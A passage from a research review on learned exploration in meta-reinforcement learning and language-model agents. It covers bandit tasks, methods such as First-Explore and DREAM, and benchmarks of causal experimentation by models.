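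The evidence for this mechanism is thin. Rentschler and Roberts ran the same bandit many times, each time first filling the agent's context with different random play. The agent's choices differed widely between runs at first and became more alike as it gained experience. A greedy agent could produce the same pattern. When it has no information about three similar arms, its estimates of their values are nearly equal, so almost anything can determine which one it chooses. It then abandons arms that give less reward than it estimated, as in Duan and colleagues' bandits. The study has no plain greedy baseline that would help rule this out.

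Training also works against the proposed mechanism. Suppose q is the network's estimate for an arm, r is the reward, and q varies only with irrelevant details. For a fixed amount of evidence, the usual squared-error loss is

E[(r − q)²] = Var(r) + (E[q] − E[r])² + Var(q)

The last term is the spread that pseudo-Thompson sampling needs, but it also adds to the loss, so better training should shrink it. This kind of exploration would then be a side effect of imperfect learning.

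The earlier bandit with a safe arm and an unknown arm could distinguish between the explanations. A greedy agent would never try the unknown arm, a Thompson sampler would try it at a random moment, and an agent that had learned to value later rewards would try it immediately if it had enough pulls. Rentschler and Roberts did not report such a test.

Rentschler and Roberts do not specify whether the random play in the context came from the task under test. If it did, the agent had information about the arms before it made any choices. If it came from other tasks, it may have supplied the variation that looked like random sampling. The related transformer in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) starts each test with an empty context. With an empty context, an agent that always chooses the arm with the highest estimate would make the same first choice in every run.

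No direct replication of the pseudo-Thompson result seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest test, *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026), examined transformers that learned bandit tasks by predicting actions from examples. In theory, one such method amounts to Thompson sampling, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network.

Chen and colleagues checked two properties that any such sampler must have. Its choice probabilities should depend only on the number of pulls and the total reward from each arm, so sorting the history by reward should not change them. Its current probabilities should also equal the average of its later probabilities across futures generated from its own predictions, because a Bayesian cannot expect to change its mind in a particular direction. The models failed every test of the first property. Tests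 of the second applied only to the versions that also predicted rewards, and those versions failed all but two. One version failed even though it earned almost the same reward as Thompson sampling in some bandits.

Each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect even small departures, so the failures may matter little in practice. Chen and colleagues also used a different training method from Rentschler and Roberts. Pseudo-Thompson sampling even requires sensitivity to the order of events, although Chen and colleagues found shifts that did not average out the way random draws would. Still, their results weaken the inference from a Thompson-like score to a Thompson-like process, and Rentschler and Roberts' explanation depends on that inference.

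### Longer credit, better questions

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, tested the credit condition in a task whose optimal policy they could compute. The agent has to name a hidden answer and can first query tools that give unreliable evidence. Each query reduces the final reward. Transformers rewarded only for the final outcome, with no examples of good queries, ended up closer to the optimal policy than to any of the three simpler strategies in the comparison.

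Wu and colleagues then rewarded the agent after each query for how much its best guess had improved, minus a penalty for the query, and varied how much later rewards counted towards earlier queries. If later rewards don't count, the best strategy is to make a query only when the expected improvement from that one result exceeds the penalty. If they count fully, the best strategy is the same as when the agent is rewarded for the final outcome.

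The two strategies lead to different behavior when pieces of evidence are useful only in combination. Suppose the answer is "yes" if two hidden coins match and "no" if they differ. Seeing one coin leaves the odds at 50–50, so an agent that values each query separately would look at neither, even when seeing both would raise its reward by much more than the penalty for looking.

The trained agents' choices changed with the credit. In situations that the researchers chose because the two strategies disagree there, the agents agreed more with the one-step strategy at a discount of 0.50 and more with the optimal one at 0.70. A pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, showed a similar contrast between outcome reward and one-step reward when given the task in ordinary language.

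This experiment shows more clearly than the bandit experiments that long-horizon credit helps agents plan several observations together. It does not show that exploration persists without that credit, because the agents were rewarded directly for useful information after each query, whereas Rentschler and Roberts' bandit agent was not. The agents in this experiment also had an easier problem than most explorers, since the prompt told them how reliable each tool was.

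The task also loosens the first of the three conditions. Each hidden answer came up in only one episode, so the agents could not reuse it in later ones, but they still learned to gather evidence. Repetition is one way to make information useful later, but a single decision at the end of an episode is enough to make it useful.

### Where the training experience comes from

Rentschler and Roberts' agents had an advantage beyond the three conditions, because they learned from random play that covered every option, however bad the network's current estimates were. An agent that generates its own training data can stop exploring before it has learned to use what it finds, and it then lacks the experience that would reveal the mistake. According to *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023), leading meta-RL methods get stuck this way when exploring means giving up reward early on. Such a task may still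 have repetition, memory and long-horizon credit, so varied training experience is probably a condition too.

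## Giving up immediate reward to gather information

An agent can explore by taking an action with a lower expected immediate reward than another available action, to gain information that can raise its reward later. This is better evidence of learned exploration than early variety in the agent's choices. A greedy agent can also produce early variety, but it would not give up expected immediate reward for information. An agent that chose at random would sometimes pick the informative action, but not at the same point in every trial.

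Searching the maze does not clearly meet this definition, because the agent also has to search for the target to earn reward in the first episode. A cleaner test needs an action whose only benefit is the information it provides.

### A poorly paid arm that reveals the best one

Wang and colleagues tested this with a bandit that had 11 arms and allowed five pulls. One of the first ten arms, the target, gave a reward of 5, and its position changed at random between bandits. The other nine gave 1. The eleventh arm gave a tenth of the target's arm number, so a reward of 0.2 meant that the second arm was the target.

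Before the first pull, each of the first ten arms has an expected reward of (9 × 1 + 5)/10 = 1.4. The informative arm has an expected reward of only 0.55 and never gives more than 1, the least that any other arm gives.

Pulling the informative arm first gives up an average of 0.85 in immediate reward but earns far more over five pulls. An agent that pulls it once and then pulls the target four times earns 20.55 on average, compared with 11.0 for an agent that tries the other arms one by one until it finds the target. Even with only two pulls, starting with the informative arm would earn more on average, 5.55 compared with 3.2.

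The trained network pulled the informative arm first and the target arm from then on. Thompson sampling, even with the correct prior, searched through the possible targets because it acts on a guess about which arm is best, and the informative arm is never the best. UCB did worse still because it tries every arm once before repeating any, and five pulls are too few to try all 11.

This is good evidence that training on reward can produce exploration that gives up immediate reward, but weaker evidence that the network weighs the lost reward against the value of the information. The informative arm was always in the same position and every bandit lasted five pulls, so the network could have learned to always pull that arm first and use the result to choose later pulls. Varying the number of pulls would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that weighs the two should skip the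 informative arm when it has only one pull.

### A guaranteed reward that stops the search

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune) describes a bandit in which similar training mostly failed. The bandit has ten arms, and the agent gets 100 pulls. The first arm always gives 0.5. The other nine have average rewards drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each pull adds some noise. Trying an unknown arm gives up 0.5 in expected reward, but the best of the nine averages about 1.5, so an agent with 100 pulls should search for it.

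Norman and Clune trained five agents with RL², the method behind Duan and colleagues' maze agent. Four learned to pull only the arm with a guaranteed reward, and each earned exactly 50. The fifth earned about 80, which brought the average to 56.1. Thompson sampling earned 123.3, and First-Explore, Norman and Clune's method, earned 127.7.

When Norman and Clune lowered the first arm's guaranteed reward from 0.5 to 0, the RL² agents averaged 117.9. The agents did much worse when the arm gave 0.5, even though any sequence of pulls earns at least as much in that version. This contrast is more informative than RL²'s loss to First-Explore, because First-Explore also used a different network and training algorithm. Norman and Clune tuned the RL² settings separately for each version of the bandit, so poor settings are a less likely explanation.

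They found the same pattern in "treasure rooms", 9 × 9 grids containing eight hidden objects. The agent sees only its own coordinates and has ten episodes of nine steps in each room. In one version, an object's value is equally likely to be anything between −4 and 2, so touching an unknown object gives an average reward of −1. A third of the objects are positive, with an average value of 1, and the agent can return to them in later episodes. With n later episodes, trying an object and returning only if it is good has an expected value of −1 + n/3, so exploring increases expected reward only if more than three episodes remain. In the other version, values range from 0 to 2, so touching an unknown object never gives a negative reward.

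The third task was a maze with three visible goals. Each goal had a 30% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gave −1. Only the first goal reached in an episode counted. The table shows average total reward.

| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, guaranteed arm gives 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Bandit, guaranteed arm gives 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | not reported | not reported |
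| Treasure rooms, costly | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure rooms, free | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

In the treasure rooms where exploring meant giving up immediate reward, the RL² and VariBAD agents rarely moved. In the maze, they spun in place and never touched a goal.

The best possible average in the maze is 0.64. With four episodes, trying a goal in the first episode is worth −0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.5. If that goal is bad, trying another in the second is worth 0.2. A third try would be worth −0.1, so even a perfect agent would stop searching after two bad goals.

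HyperX, the method from *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, adds a novelty bonus and gradually removes it during training. In the treasure rooms where exploring lowers immediate reward, its agents moved around while they received the bonus and mostly stayed still once it was gone. Training them for ten times as long delayed this change but did not prevent it.

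The failure also occurred when the reward lost by exploring was not extreme. Norman and Clune tested treasure rooms where little more than one successful return made up for that loss. First-Explore averaged 4.4 there, and none of the other three methods exceeded 0.8.

### Why reward can teach an agent not to explore

In the earlier bandit with a safe arm and an unknown arm, even a free look paid only if the agent then picked the better arm more than 70% of the time. Now suppose the agent has ten pulls and has to use the first to try the unknown arm. If it picks the better arm with probability q on each later pull, its expected total is

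0.3 + 9(0.15 + 0.5q) = 1.65 + 4.5q

Always pulling the safe arm earns 5, so trying the unknown arm earns more only if q is above about 0.74. An untrained network's q is close to 0.5, so trying the unknown arm would earn it only 3.9.

A longer trial barely helps. With N pulls, q has to exceed 0.7 + 0.4/(N − 1), which is still 0.704 at 100 pulls.

Let p be the probability that the agent tries the unknown arm at the start, and suppose that otherwise it always pulls the safe one. Its expected total J, and the rates at which J changes with p and q, are

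J = 5(1 − p) + p(1.65 + 4.5q)

∂J/∂p = 4.5q − 3.35

∂J/∂q = 4.5p

While q is below 0.74, ∂J/∂p is negative, so training lowers p. As p falls, ∂J/∂q shrinks too, because an agent that rarely tries the unknown arm gets little practice at using the result. If q passes 0.74 before p reaches zero, training starts to raise p. Otherwise, the agent gets stuck never trying the unknown arm. This difference in timing may be why one of the five RL² agents did better than the rest.

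Wang and colleagues' informative arm was much easier to learn about. If an agent pulls it first, then finds the target with probability q on each of the other four pulls and gets 1 when it misses, it earns 4.55 + 16q on average. Five random pulls of the other arms earn an average of 7. Pulling the informative arm first is therefore better once q exceeds about 0.15, and choosing at random already gives a q of 0.10. The entropy term in training probably helped as well.

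Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues describe a "chicken-and-egg problem" in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. An agent must know how to use information to judge whether it is useful, but it can't learn to use information it doesn't have. In their simplest example, the first episode is unrewarded, so exploring gives up no reward, and one action in it reveals which later action will earn a reward of 1. An RL²-style learner still needs many samples to discover the value of exploring, because at first it earns little even after seeing which action is rewarded.

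The trap therefore has two possible causes, the reward the agent gives up to try an unknown arm and the mistakes it makes afterwards. Norman and Clune's bandit tasks do not separate them, because lowering the guaranteed reward from 0.5 to 0 removes both the loss from trying an unknown arm and the loss from continuing to choose unknown arms at random.

### Leaving the first attempts unrewarded

The simplest remedy is to ignore reward in the episodes meant for exploration. E-RL², a variant of RL², does this, so a bad result in an early episode no longer discourages exploration. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which discusses the method as a way to train language models to search while reasoning, says it mostly prevents collapse into greedy behaviour.

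The evidence from Liu and colleagues is less encouraging. In one of their grid worlds, coloured buses lead to possible goals, and a map shows where each bus goes. The E-RL² agents ignored the map and earned no more than an agent that never explored. The two-arm example suggests why, since not counting the first pull lowers the required q only from 0.74 to 0.70, the same threshold as for a free look.

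Norman and Clune raise two further objections. When several exploratory episodes precede a success, the training algorithm has to assign credit to the ones that helped. The designer also has to fix the number of unrewarded episodes in advance, although harder tasks may need more of them.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language-model agents. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions using a search engine over several attempts, with a written reflection after each. By default, every attempt could earn reward for a correct answer. They also tried giving designated exploration attempts no reward of their own, and report that this helped on a set of questions that required many searches. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes a similar approach, with a first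 episode for gathering information and a second for using it.

Neither directly tests the trap, since neither offers the agent a safe reward that it must give up in order to learn. A pretrained language model may also be less vulnerable to the trap. It can often use a relevant document before any reinforcement learning, so its q may start well above chance.

Rentschler and Roberts trained on random play, which may also solve this problem, but they did not test it on a task where exploring means giving up an action with a higher immediate reward.

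### Training exploration separately

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes that many methods use separate networks for exploring and exploiting. First-Explore trains two policies that share most of one network. The exploring policy plays an episode, and the exploiting policy then plays another with access to everything the exploring policy has seen so far.

Training makes an exploratory episode more likely if the exploiting policy then beats its best previous score on that task. It also reinforces exploiting episodes that match or beat that score. The exploiting policy can therefore learn to use information even while exploration would still lower total reward. In the two-arm example, q can improve without p falling.

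After training, Norman and Clune try different numbers of exploratory episodes and keep the number that gives the highest total reward. In the treasure rooms where exploring sacrifices immediate reward, the agent explored for two episodes and then exploited. It averaged a total reward of 2.0, while a perfect explorer limited to one exploratory episode and no further search could average 1.78.

First-Explore credits an exploratory episode only for improving the next exploiting episode, so it can miss information that becomes useful only after further exploration. Norman and Clune give the example of exploring a plain over four days, starting from the centre each morning. Walking a spiral on the first day covers as much new ground as exploring one quarter of the plain, but the explorer must then cross old ground on the following days. They also warn that the exploring policy does not avoid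 negative rewards, which could be dangerous if it controlled a robot in a real kitchen.

Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, lets the agent learn to use information before it has learned to find it. Each training task has an identity number, which an encoder turns into a summary, z. The exploiting policy learns to use z to earn reward. A penalty on the amount of information in z removes details that don't help, such as the colour of a kitchen wall.

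A separate exploring policy then learns to recover z from experience. Its reward at each step is

log q(z | experience after the step) − log q(z | experience before it) − c

where q is now a learned estimate of how probable z is, and c is a small cost that discourages wasted steps. In a new task, the identity number is no help, so the exploiting policy uses the z inferred from exploration.

Liu and colleagues prove that optimising these separate objectives also maximises task reward, assuming that the networks can represent the solution and that the exploratory episode is long enough to reveal everything relevant.

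In the grid worlds, the DREAM agent rode the useful buses to learn where they went, or read the map if there was one. It ignored the grey buses, which never led anywhere useful. When the researchers removed the penalty on z, the agent wasted its exploratory episode on the grey buses.

They also built a 3D task in which a sign behind a barrier showed the colour of the object to collect. The reward was 1 for the correct object and −1 for a wrong one. Only DREAM learned to walk around the barrier and read the sign, while the agents trained end to end avoided the objects altogether. The task had only three versions, one for each colour, so it provides little evidence about exploration in unfamiliar settings. Norman and Clune doubt that DREAM would scale to training where every task is new, because the identity number of an unseen task gives it no usable information.

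*MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) rewards an exploration policy more directly for identifying its task. It trains two predictors of the next observation and reward, one given the task's identity and the other given only the agent's experience so far. The exploration policy's reward is the second predictor's error minus the first's, plus a share of the ordinary task reward.

An observation earns a high exploration reward if a predictor that is given the task predicts it much better than one that isn't. Random noise earns a reward close to zero because neither predictor can anticipate it. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a navigation task with a noisy region. Late in training, the informed predictor's average error there was 1.312, but the exploration reward was −0.006. The reward therefore gives an agent little incentive to watch noise such as the random display in Viteri and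 colleagues' machine.

The information reward still applies to learning about any difference between tasks, including those that don't affect what the agent should do. Norman and Clune point out that an agent trained this way may spend its time learning the exact penalty for each bad action. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, performance dropped sharply without the information reward. Mixing in task reward improved results on a running task, probably because the task reward itself revealed which task the agent was in.

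### How much of the exploration is still learned

One could object that these remedies have the designers specify exploration instead of letting the agent learn it. This is largely true of MetaCURE, which rewards the agent for gathering information whether or not it is useful, so its success is poor evidence that task reward alone is enough for learning to explore.

DREAM also rewards the agent for gathering information, but the task reward determines which information counts. Its designers gave the agent a separate exploratory episode and a reward for recovering the information the exploiting policy needed, but they did not tell it to read the map or ignore the grey buses.

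First-Explore adds no reward for information itself. An exploratory episode counts as good only if the agent gets more reward afterwards, so later reward shapes how the agent explores. But Norman and Clune built in the exploring policy and used a search after training to set how long it ran. The agent never had to learn whether information was worth the reward it gave up. Wang and colleagues' informative-arm network comes closer to learning this, since a single policy trained on total reward passed up a higher immediate reward to pull the informative arm.

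Researchers could test whether task reward can sustain exploration that sacrifices immediate reward in an agent that has already learned to use what it finds. They could train a single policy to copy First-Explore's combined behaviour, then continue training it on total reward alone. In the two-arm example, the policy should keep exploring if q is already above 0.74. Norman and Clune do not report this experiment. HyperX is only a partial test, because its agents had not learned to exploit what they found by the time the bonus disappeared.

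## Learning to run experiments on hidden properties

In Wang and colleagues' bandit, a single pull of the informative arm revealed the answer. Most hidden facts are harder to discover. To find the heaviest of several identical-looking boxes, for instance, an agent has to push them and infer their weights from how they move. Such a push is an experiment, an action chosen because its possible results would distinguish between hypotheses the agent has not yet ruled out.

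### Experiments and new ground

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu et al., 2026) uses a task in which the value of a test is easy to calculate. The learner places objects on a machine, which switches on or stays off. There are four objects, and some are "nexioms". Under a disjunctive rule, any single nexiom switches the machine on. Under a conjunctive rule, all the nexioms must be on it together. With 16 possible sets of nexioms and two rules, there are 32 hypotheses, or 30 if at least one object must be a nexiom.

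| First test | Hypotheses predicting "on" | Hypotheses predicting "off" | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 9 | 21 | 0.88 bits |
| Two objects | 15 | 15 | 1 bit |
| Three objects | 21 | 9 | 0.88 bits |
| All four objects | 30 | 0 | 0 bits |

Samiei and colleagues measure the information from a test as log₂(N before / N after), where N is the number of hypotheses that fit the results so far. Testing two objects halves the 30 hypotheses whether or not the machine switches on, so it gives one bit. Testing one object gives 1.74 bits if the machine switches on and 0.51 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.88 if every hypothesis is equally likely.

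All of these tests are equally new at the start, but the learner would learn nothing from placing all four objects on the machine. An agent that only sought novelty would have no reason to avoid that test. Repeating an experiment can also be informative. For example, tossing a suspicious coin again helps to decide whether it is biased.

The two behaviours often look alike, because trying every combination would also eventually settle the question. They are easiest to tell apart when there is too little time to try everything, or when the best next test depends on the last result.

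### Four blocks and a tower

In *Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Denil, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks to identify hidden physical properties. In one task, four blocks of the same size stand in a row and can only move up and down. Their masses change at random from one episode to the next. At each step, the agent either pokes one block with a fixed force or names one as the heaviest. Naming a block ends the episode, with a positive reward if the answer is right and a negative one if it is wrong. The agent also gets a negative reward if it has not answered after 100 steps.

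Poking costs nothing directly, so the price of information comes from discounting. Suppose the rewards are +1 and −1. An agent that would be right with probability p can expect 2p − 1 if it answers now. One more poke is worthwhile only if it raises that probability to a p′ for which

γ(2p′ − 1) > 2p − 1

If p is 0.9, the poke has to raise it to about 0.921 when γ is 0.95, but only to about 0.904 when γ is 0.99.

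With these rewards, the agents also avoid settling for a safe reward, as most RL² agents did in the bandit with a guaranteed arm. An untrained agent names the right block a quarter of the time, for an expected reward of −0.5, so delaying its answer reduces its expected loss. No safe reward is available while it learns to interpret the blocks' movements.

Denil and colleagues controlled the difficulty with a parameter β. They drew the mass of one "heavy" block, on a scale from 0 to 1, from a Beta(β, 1) distribution and the masses of the three "light" blocks from Beta(1, β). The chance that a given light block weighs more than 0.5 is 0.5 to the power β, which is one in eight when β is 3 and about one in a thousand when β is 10. Problems with a high β are therefore easier, because a block that is clearly heavy is almost certainly the heaviest, while at a low β another block may well be heavier.

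Accordingly, with γ at 0.95, agents trained on the easiest problems answered as soon as they found a heavy block, while those trained on the hardest were strongly biased against answering before making four pokes, the fewest that can reach every block. This result is based on episode length, so it does not prove that the agents poked four different blocks. It also compares separate agents, each of which could have learned one habit suited to its training problems.

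Individual agents also adjusted how long they poked to each problem. With γ at 0.99, they poked for longer when the two heaviest blocks were close in mass. An agent cannot see the difference in mass in advance, so the number of pokes must have depended on what the earlier ones revealed. The relationship was clear but noisy, and Denil and colleagues plot it for only two agents.

In the other task, a tower of five blocks always looks the same at the start, but invisible joints hold some of them together. The agent has to say how many separate pieces there are, from one to five, with each number equally likely. Some agents pushed single blocks, while others drove a large ball called the "fist" into the tower. The best half of the training runs solved the task almost perfectly.

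### What the controls rule out

An agent could do well on the tower by hitting it and then answering after a fixed number of steps. To test whether a trained agent did this, Denil and colleagues shortened its time steps from 0.1 seconds to as little as 0.01, so the tower took up to ten times as many steps to fall. Over most of the range, the agent took about the same real time to answer as before, and its accuracy dropped only a little. It was therefore waiting for something it observed, presumably the blocks coming apart, rather than counting steps. However, waiting for a tower to fall does not involve choosing what to test.

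Another control did test that choice. Whenever a trained agent tried to poke or push something, the researchers substituted a random action of the same kind, but the agent still decided when to answer and what answer to give. Its accuracy fell in every version of both tasks.

The agents' choices clearly mattered, but random poking is a weak baseline. Four random pokes reach an average of 2.7 different blocks, and all four only 9% of the time. An agent that poked each block once from left to right, ignoring the results, would do better. The networks had also trained only on sequences of their own actions, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar data rather than poorer evidence.

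Choosing tests can help people learn even when the evidence is the same. In Samiei and colleagues' study, some adults chose their own tests, and others watched the tests and results of a participant who had chosen. Under the conjunctive rule, 69% of the adults who chose their tests identified the nexioms, compared with 45% of those who watched.

Denil and colleagues' agents varied their number of pokes with the difference in mass between the objects. This is better evidence that they were experimenting, because a fixed routine could not produce that pattern.

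These experiments can't show whether the agents had a drive for information. The agents were rewarded for correct answers, so gathering information was the whole task, and an agent with such a drive would have behaved much like one without it. Answering also ended the episode, so the experiments couldn't test whether an agent would stop poking once it had settled the question.

### Interventions on a hidden causal graph

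In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues used similar training to teach agents about causes. Each episode has five variables in a fixed order, and a variable can affect only later ones, so there are no loops. The link between each pair has a weight of −1, 0 or +1, which gives 59,049 possible graphs. A variable's value is the weighted sum of its causes plus some noise, and one variable is always hidden from the agent.

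Each episode starts with a four-step information phase. At each step, the agent sets one of the four visible variables to 5 and sees the values of the others. In the one-step test phase that follows, the environment sets a visible variable to −5 and shows the agent which one. The agent then picks a variable and receives its value as reward. The agent gets no reward during the information phase, except a penalty of 10 if it tries to answer early.

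Suppose A affects B with a weight of −1, and neither has other causes. If the environment sets A to −5, B rises to about 5, so the agent should pick B. If the environment sets B to −5 instead, A stays near 0. An agent that knew only that A and B tend to move in opposite directions would wrongly expect A to be high. The agent can learn which variable affects the other by setting each in turn during the information phase.

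After training, Dasgupta and colleagues tested the agents on 408 graphs that did not match any training graph, even after relabelling the variables. Picking a variable at random would earn −1.25 on average. Agents that chose their own interventions earned significantly more than agents that intervened at random. This comparison is fairer than Denil and colleagues', because the agents that intervened at random had also trained that way and so had learned to interpret random interventions.

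Intervening helped most when the invisible variable affected several visible ones, since observation alone often cannot separate its influence from a direct link between them. In those cases, agents that could intervene did significantly better than agents that could only choose what to observe. Across all graphs, the difference was marginally significant (p = 0.06).

Dasgupta and colleagues call the agent's chosen interventions "tailored", a stronger claim than their comparison with random interventions supports. They note that an agent generally has to set each of the four visible variables once to work out the graph, and it has exactly four steps. Setting each variable once in a fixed order would therefore be hard to improve on, whatever the agent observes along the way. Random interventions cover all four variables only 9% of the time. Training on reward may have produced a good experimental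 plan that no one had specified, but the agent could be using the same plan for every graph.

In a harder task, training on reward did not produce useful experiments. Wang, King and colleagues (2021) built *Alchemy*, a game in which players use potions to turn stones into more valuable ones. Each game lasts ten rounds and uses one of 167,424 possible sets of rules for the stones and potions. The two trained agents scored about 140 and 156, close to the 146 scored by a script that used potions at random until a stone reached the highest value. An ideal observer scored 284. One of the agents did no better in a version without 3D vision or movement, so those demands were not the main problem.

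Wang, King and colleagues conclude that the agent they analysed had not learned regularities shared by every game, such as potions coming in pairs with opposite effects. An agent that doesn't know these regularities learns much less from each test. Each test uses up a potion, so the agents may also have faced the chicken-and-egg problem.

### Language models choose their own tests

Researchers now give similar problems to agents built on language models. Most of these studies test existing models without training them on the task, so the scores measure how well the models experiment but not whether they learned to do so from reward. Wu, Wang and Yao's query-buying agents, which learned from reward, are an exception.

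*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) describes another model trained to choose interventions, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It proposes four interventions at a time and learns through preference training to favour some proposals over others. Its prompt includes the causal graph, so it has to choose useful measurements of known links rather than discover which links exist.

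Samiei and colleagues gave six language models the nexiom machine and let them decide what to test and when to stop. Two of the four objects were always nexioms. The table shows the number of trials in which the model or person identified both the nexioms and the rule.

| Learner | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
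| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 solved a larger share of the trials than the adults did. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that it was less accurate than the top human participants under the conjunctive rule, but they defined that group as people who got everything right. The 24 trials also use each of six pairs of nexioms four times, so they provide less evidence than 24 different problems would.

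GPT-5 was accurate but not especially efficient. A single nexiom works the same way under both rules, so the 30 hypotheses describe only 26 different machines, and telling them all apart takes at least five yes-or-no tests. In the conjunctive trials it solved, GPT-5 averaged about 10.4 tests, compared with 11.2 for adults. There are only 15 combinations of objects, so trying most of them could explain much of this success. However, GPT-5 partly adapted the number of objects it tested to the remaining uncertainty, which suggests that it was doing more than working through a list.

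*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) uses a task with far too many possible tests for an agent to try them all. The agent sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6. On each of up to 45 turns, it guesses the rule, proposes another three numbers and learns whether they fit the hidden rule. The psychologist Peter Wason devised the original task for people in 1960, with "any three numbers in increasing order" as the rule. Many participants kept proposing numbers that fitted their own guess.

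Suppose the agent guesses "even numbers going up by two". The sequence 10, 12, 14 fits both this guess and Wason's rule, so testing it cannot distinguish them. The agent could distinguish them by testing 1, 5, 20, which fits Wason's rule but not the guess.

Jhaveri and colleagues tested eleven models, counting versions with and without a reasoning step separately. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though neither model is recent. The models often proposed numbers that fitted their current guess, and models that did this less often tended to succeed more often. Prompting the models to consider opposites, or to describe both the rule and its complement, raised average success among the six reasoning models from 42% to about 56%. The researchers also trained models to imitate the improved behaviour rather than learn from outcomes.

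The share of tests that violate the current guess is a poor measure of how well a model experiments. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, although the number of tests violating its guess for each test that fit it fell from 0.50 to 0.14. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), which turns the task into a search for hidden properties of words, explains that a test that fits the guess can refute it if the guess is broader than the true rule. For example, if the guess is "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 5, 20 fits the guess but gets a no. A test is useful if the hypotheses predict different results for it, whether or not it fits the current guess.

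### Finding causes on a budget

Agents can sometimes answer correctly without good experiments. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *CausaLab* (2026), an agent studies records of crystals, can change the properties of one crystal, and then has to predict the frequency of another. When GPT-5.2 could only read the records, it predicted 92% of frequencies correctly on problems with six variables, but its causal graphs had an F1 score of only 0.47 out of 1 (F1 penalises both missing and invented links). When it could also intervene, its graph score rose to 0.80, but its prediction accuracy fell to 80%. Agents used only about half of their available interventions in both failed and successful runs, and failed runs often ended with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own data.

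*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) charges the agent for every observation and experiment. The agent has to name the variables that directly affect an outcome, and random strings replace the variable names so that general knowledge doesn't help. Suppose X affects the outcome only through Z. Changing X then changes the outcome, just as it would if X affected it directly. To tell the two cases apart, the agent has to change X while holding Z fixed, a design called a controlled experiment in the paper.

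In a comparison of six models on the same 15 problems, two ran about ten controlled experiments per episode and the other four ran at most one. GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right causes in all 15 problems.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an especially clear example of the difference between covering new ground and experimenting, because it mostly used extra budget to test more variables without controlling for the others. With a budget 125 times larger, its success rate rose from 17% to 78%, but it ran controlled experiments only at the top budget, and in only 15% of episodes there. Between the lowest and highest budgets, the share of its errors accounted for by variables it had never tested fell from 90% to zero, while the share accounted for by variables it had tested without holding the others fixed rose from 6% to 81%, although only 16 errors were left to classify at the highest budget.

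Given data from controlled experiments that someone else had run, the model identified the right causes in 14 of 15 problems, compared with 9 of 15 given data from uncontrolled ones. Liu, Peng and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors across their study to how agents gathered evidence rather than how they interpreted it. That figure may be too high, because they count a variable as untested if an agent worked out its role from observations instead of by intervening.

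They also found that a written five-step procedure led three models to run controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted, but the models solved only 87%, 73% and 40% of the problems. Running a controlled experiment is therefore weak evidence that an agent can plan a whole investigation.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests longer investigations. The agent has 15 experiments to find out why a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, is producing less than it should. It can adjust about 25 controls, whose causal roles are randomly assigned. The agent passes if its repair achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and its explanation is largely correct. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

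The two GPT-6 models tested a relevant control on its own in more than 90% of cases, so choosing one was not their main difficulty. But only about half of their investigations ever tried a working repair. Across all models, agents that had tried a working repair recommended it 95% of the time. Memory also limited some agents, because by default they saw only the latest result and their own notes. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose to 56%, from 41% in its first run.

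Here too, a simple script with a fixed plan did almost as well at finding repairs. It ranked the controls by how closely they tracked the system's output and then tested them, repairing 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. The script had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory and not having to phrase its requests in ordinary language, but it could not explain the causes well.

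Repairing some of the faults required two controls. When the controls worked mainly in combination, GPT-6 Astra repaired 61% of the systems and GPT-6.1 Sol 50%, while Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 3% of a larger set of cases. When two separate causes each explained part of the loss, none of the models repaired more than 6%. The agents rarely recommended repairs for both causes, which is consistent with their having stopped looking after finding something that helped.

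## Exploration copied from demonstrations and exploration learned from outcomes

Most of these language models learned to experiment in earlier training, possibly by imitation. In imitated exploration, a network learns to predict an explorer's next action and explores by acting on its predictions, even if exploring never earned it any reward. In outcome-driven exploration, a policy explores because doing so raised its own reward during training. The two can produce the same behavior, but only outcome-driven exploration is direct evidence that reward can make an agent seek information.

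### Copying a learner

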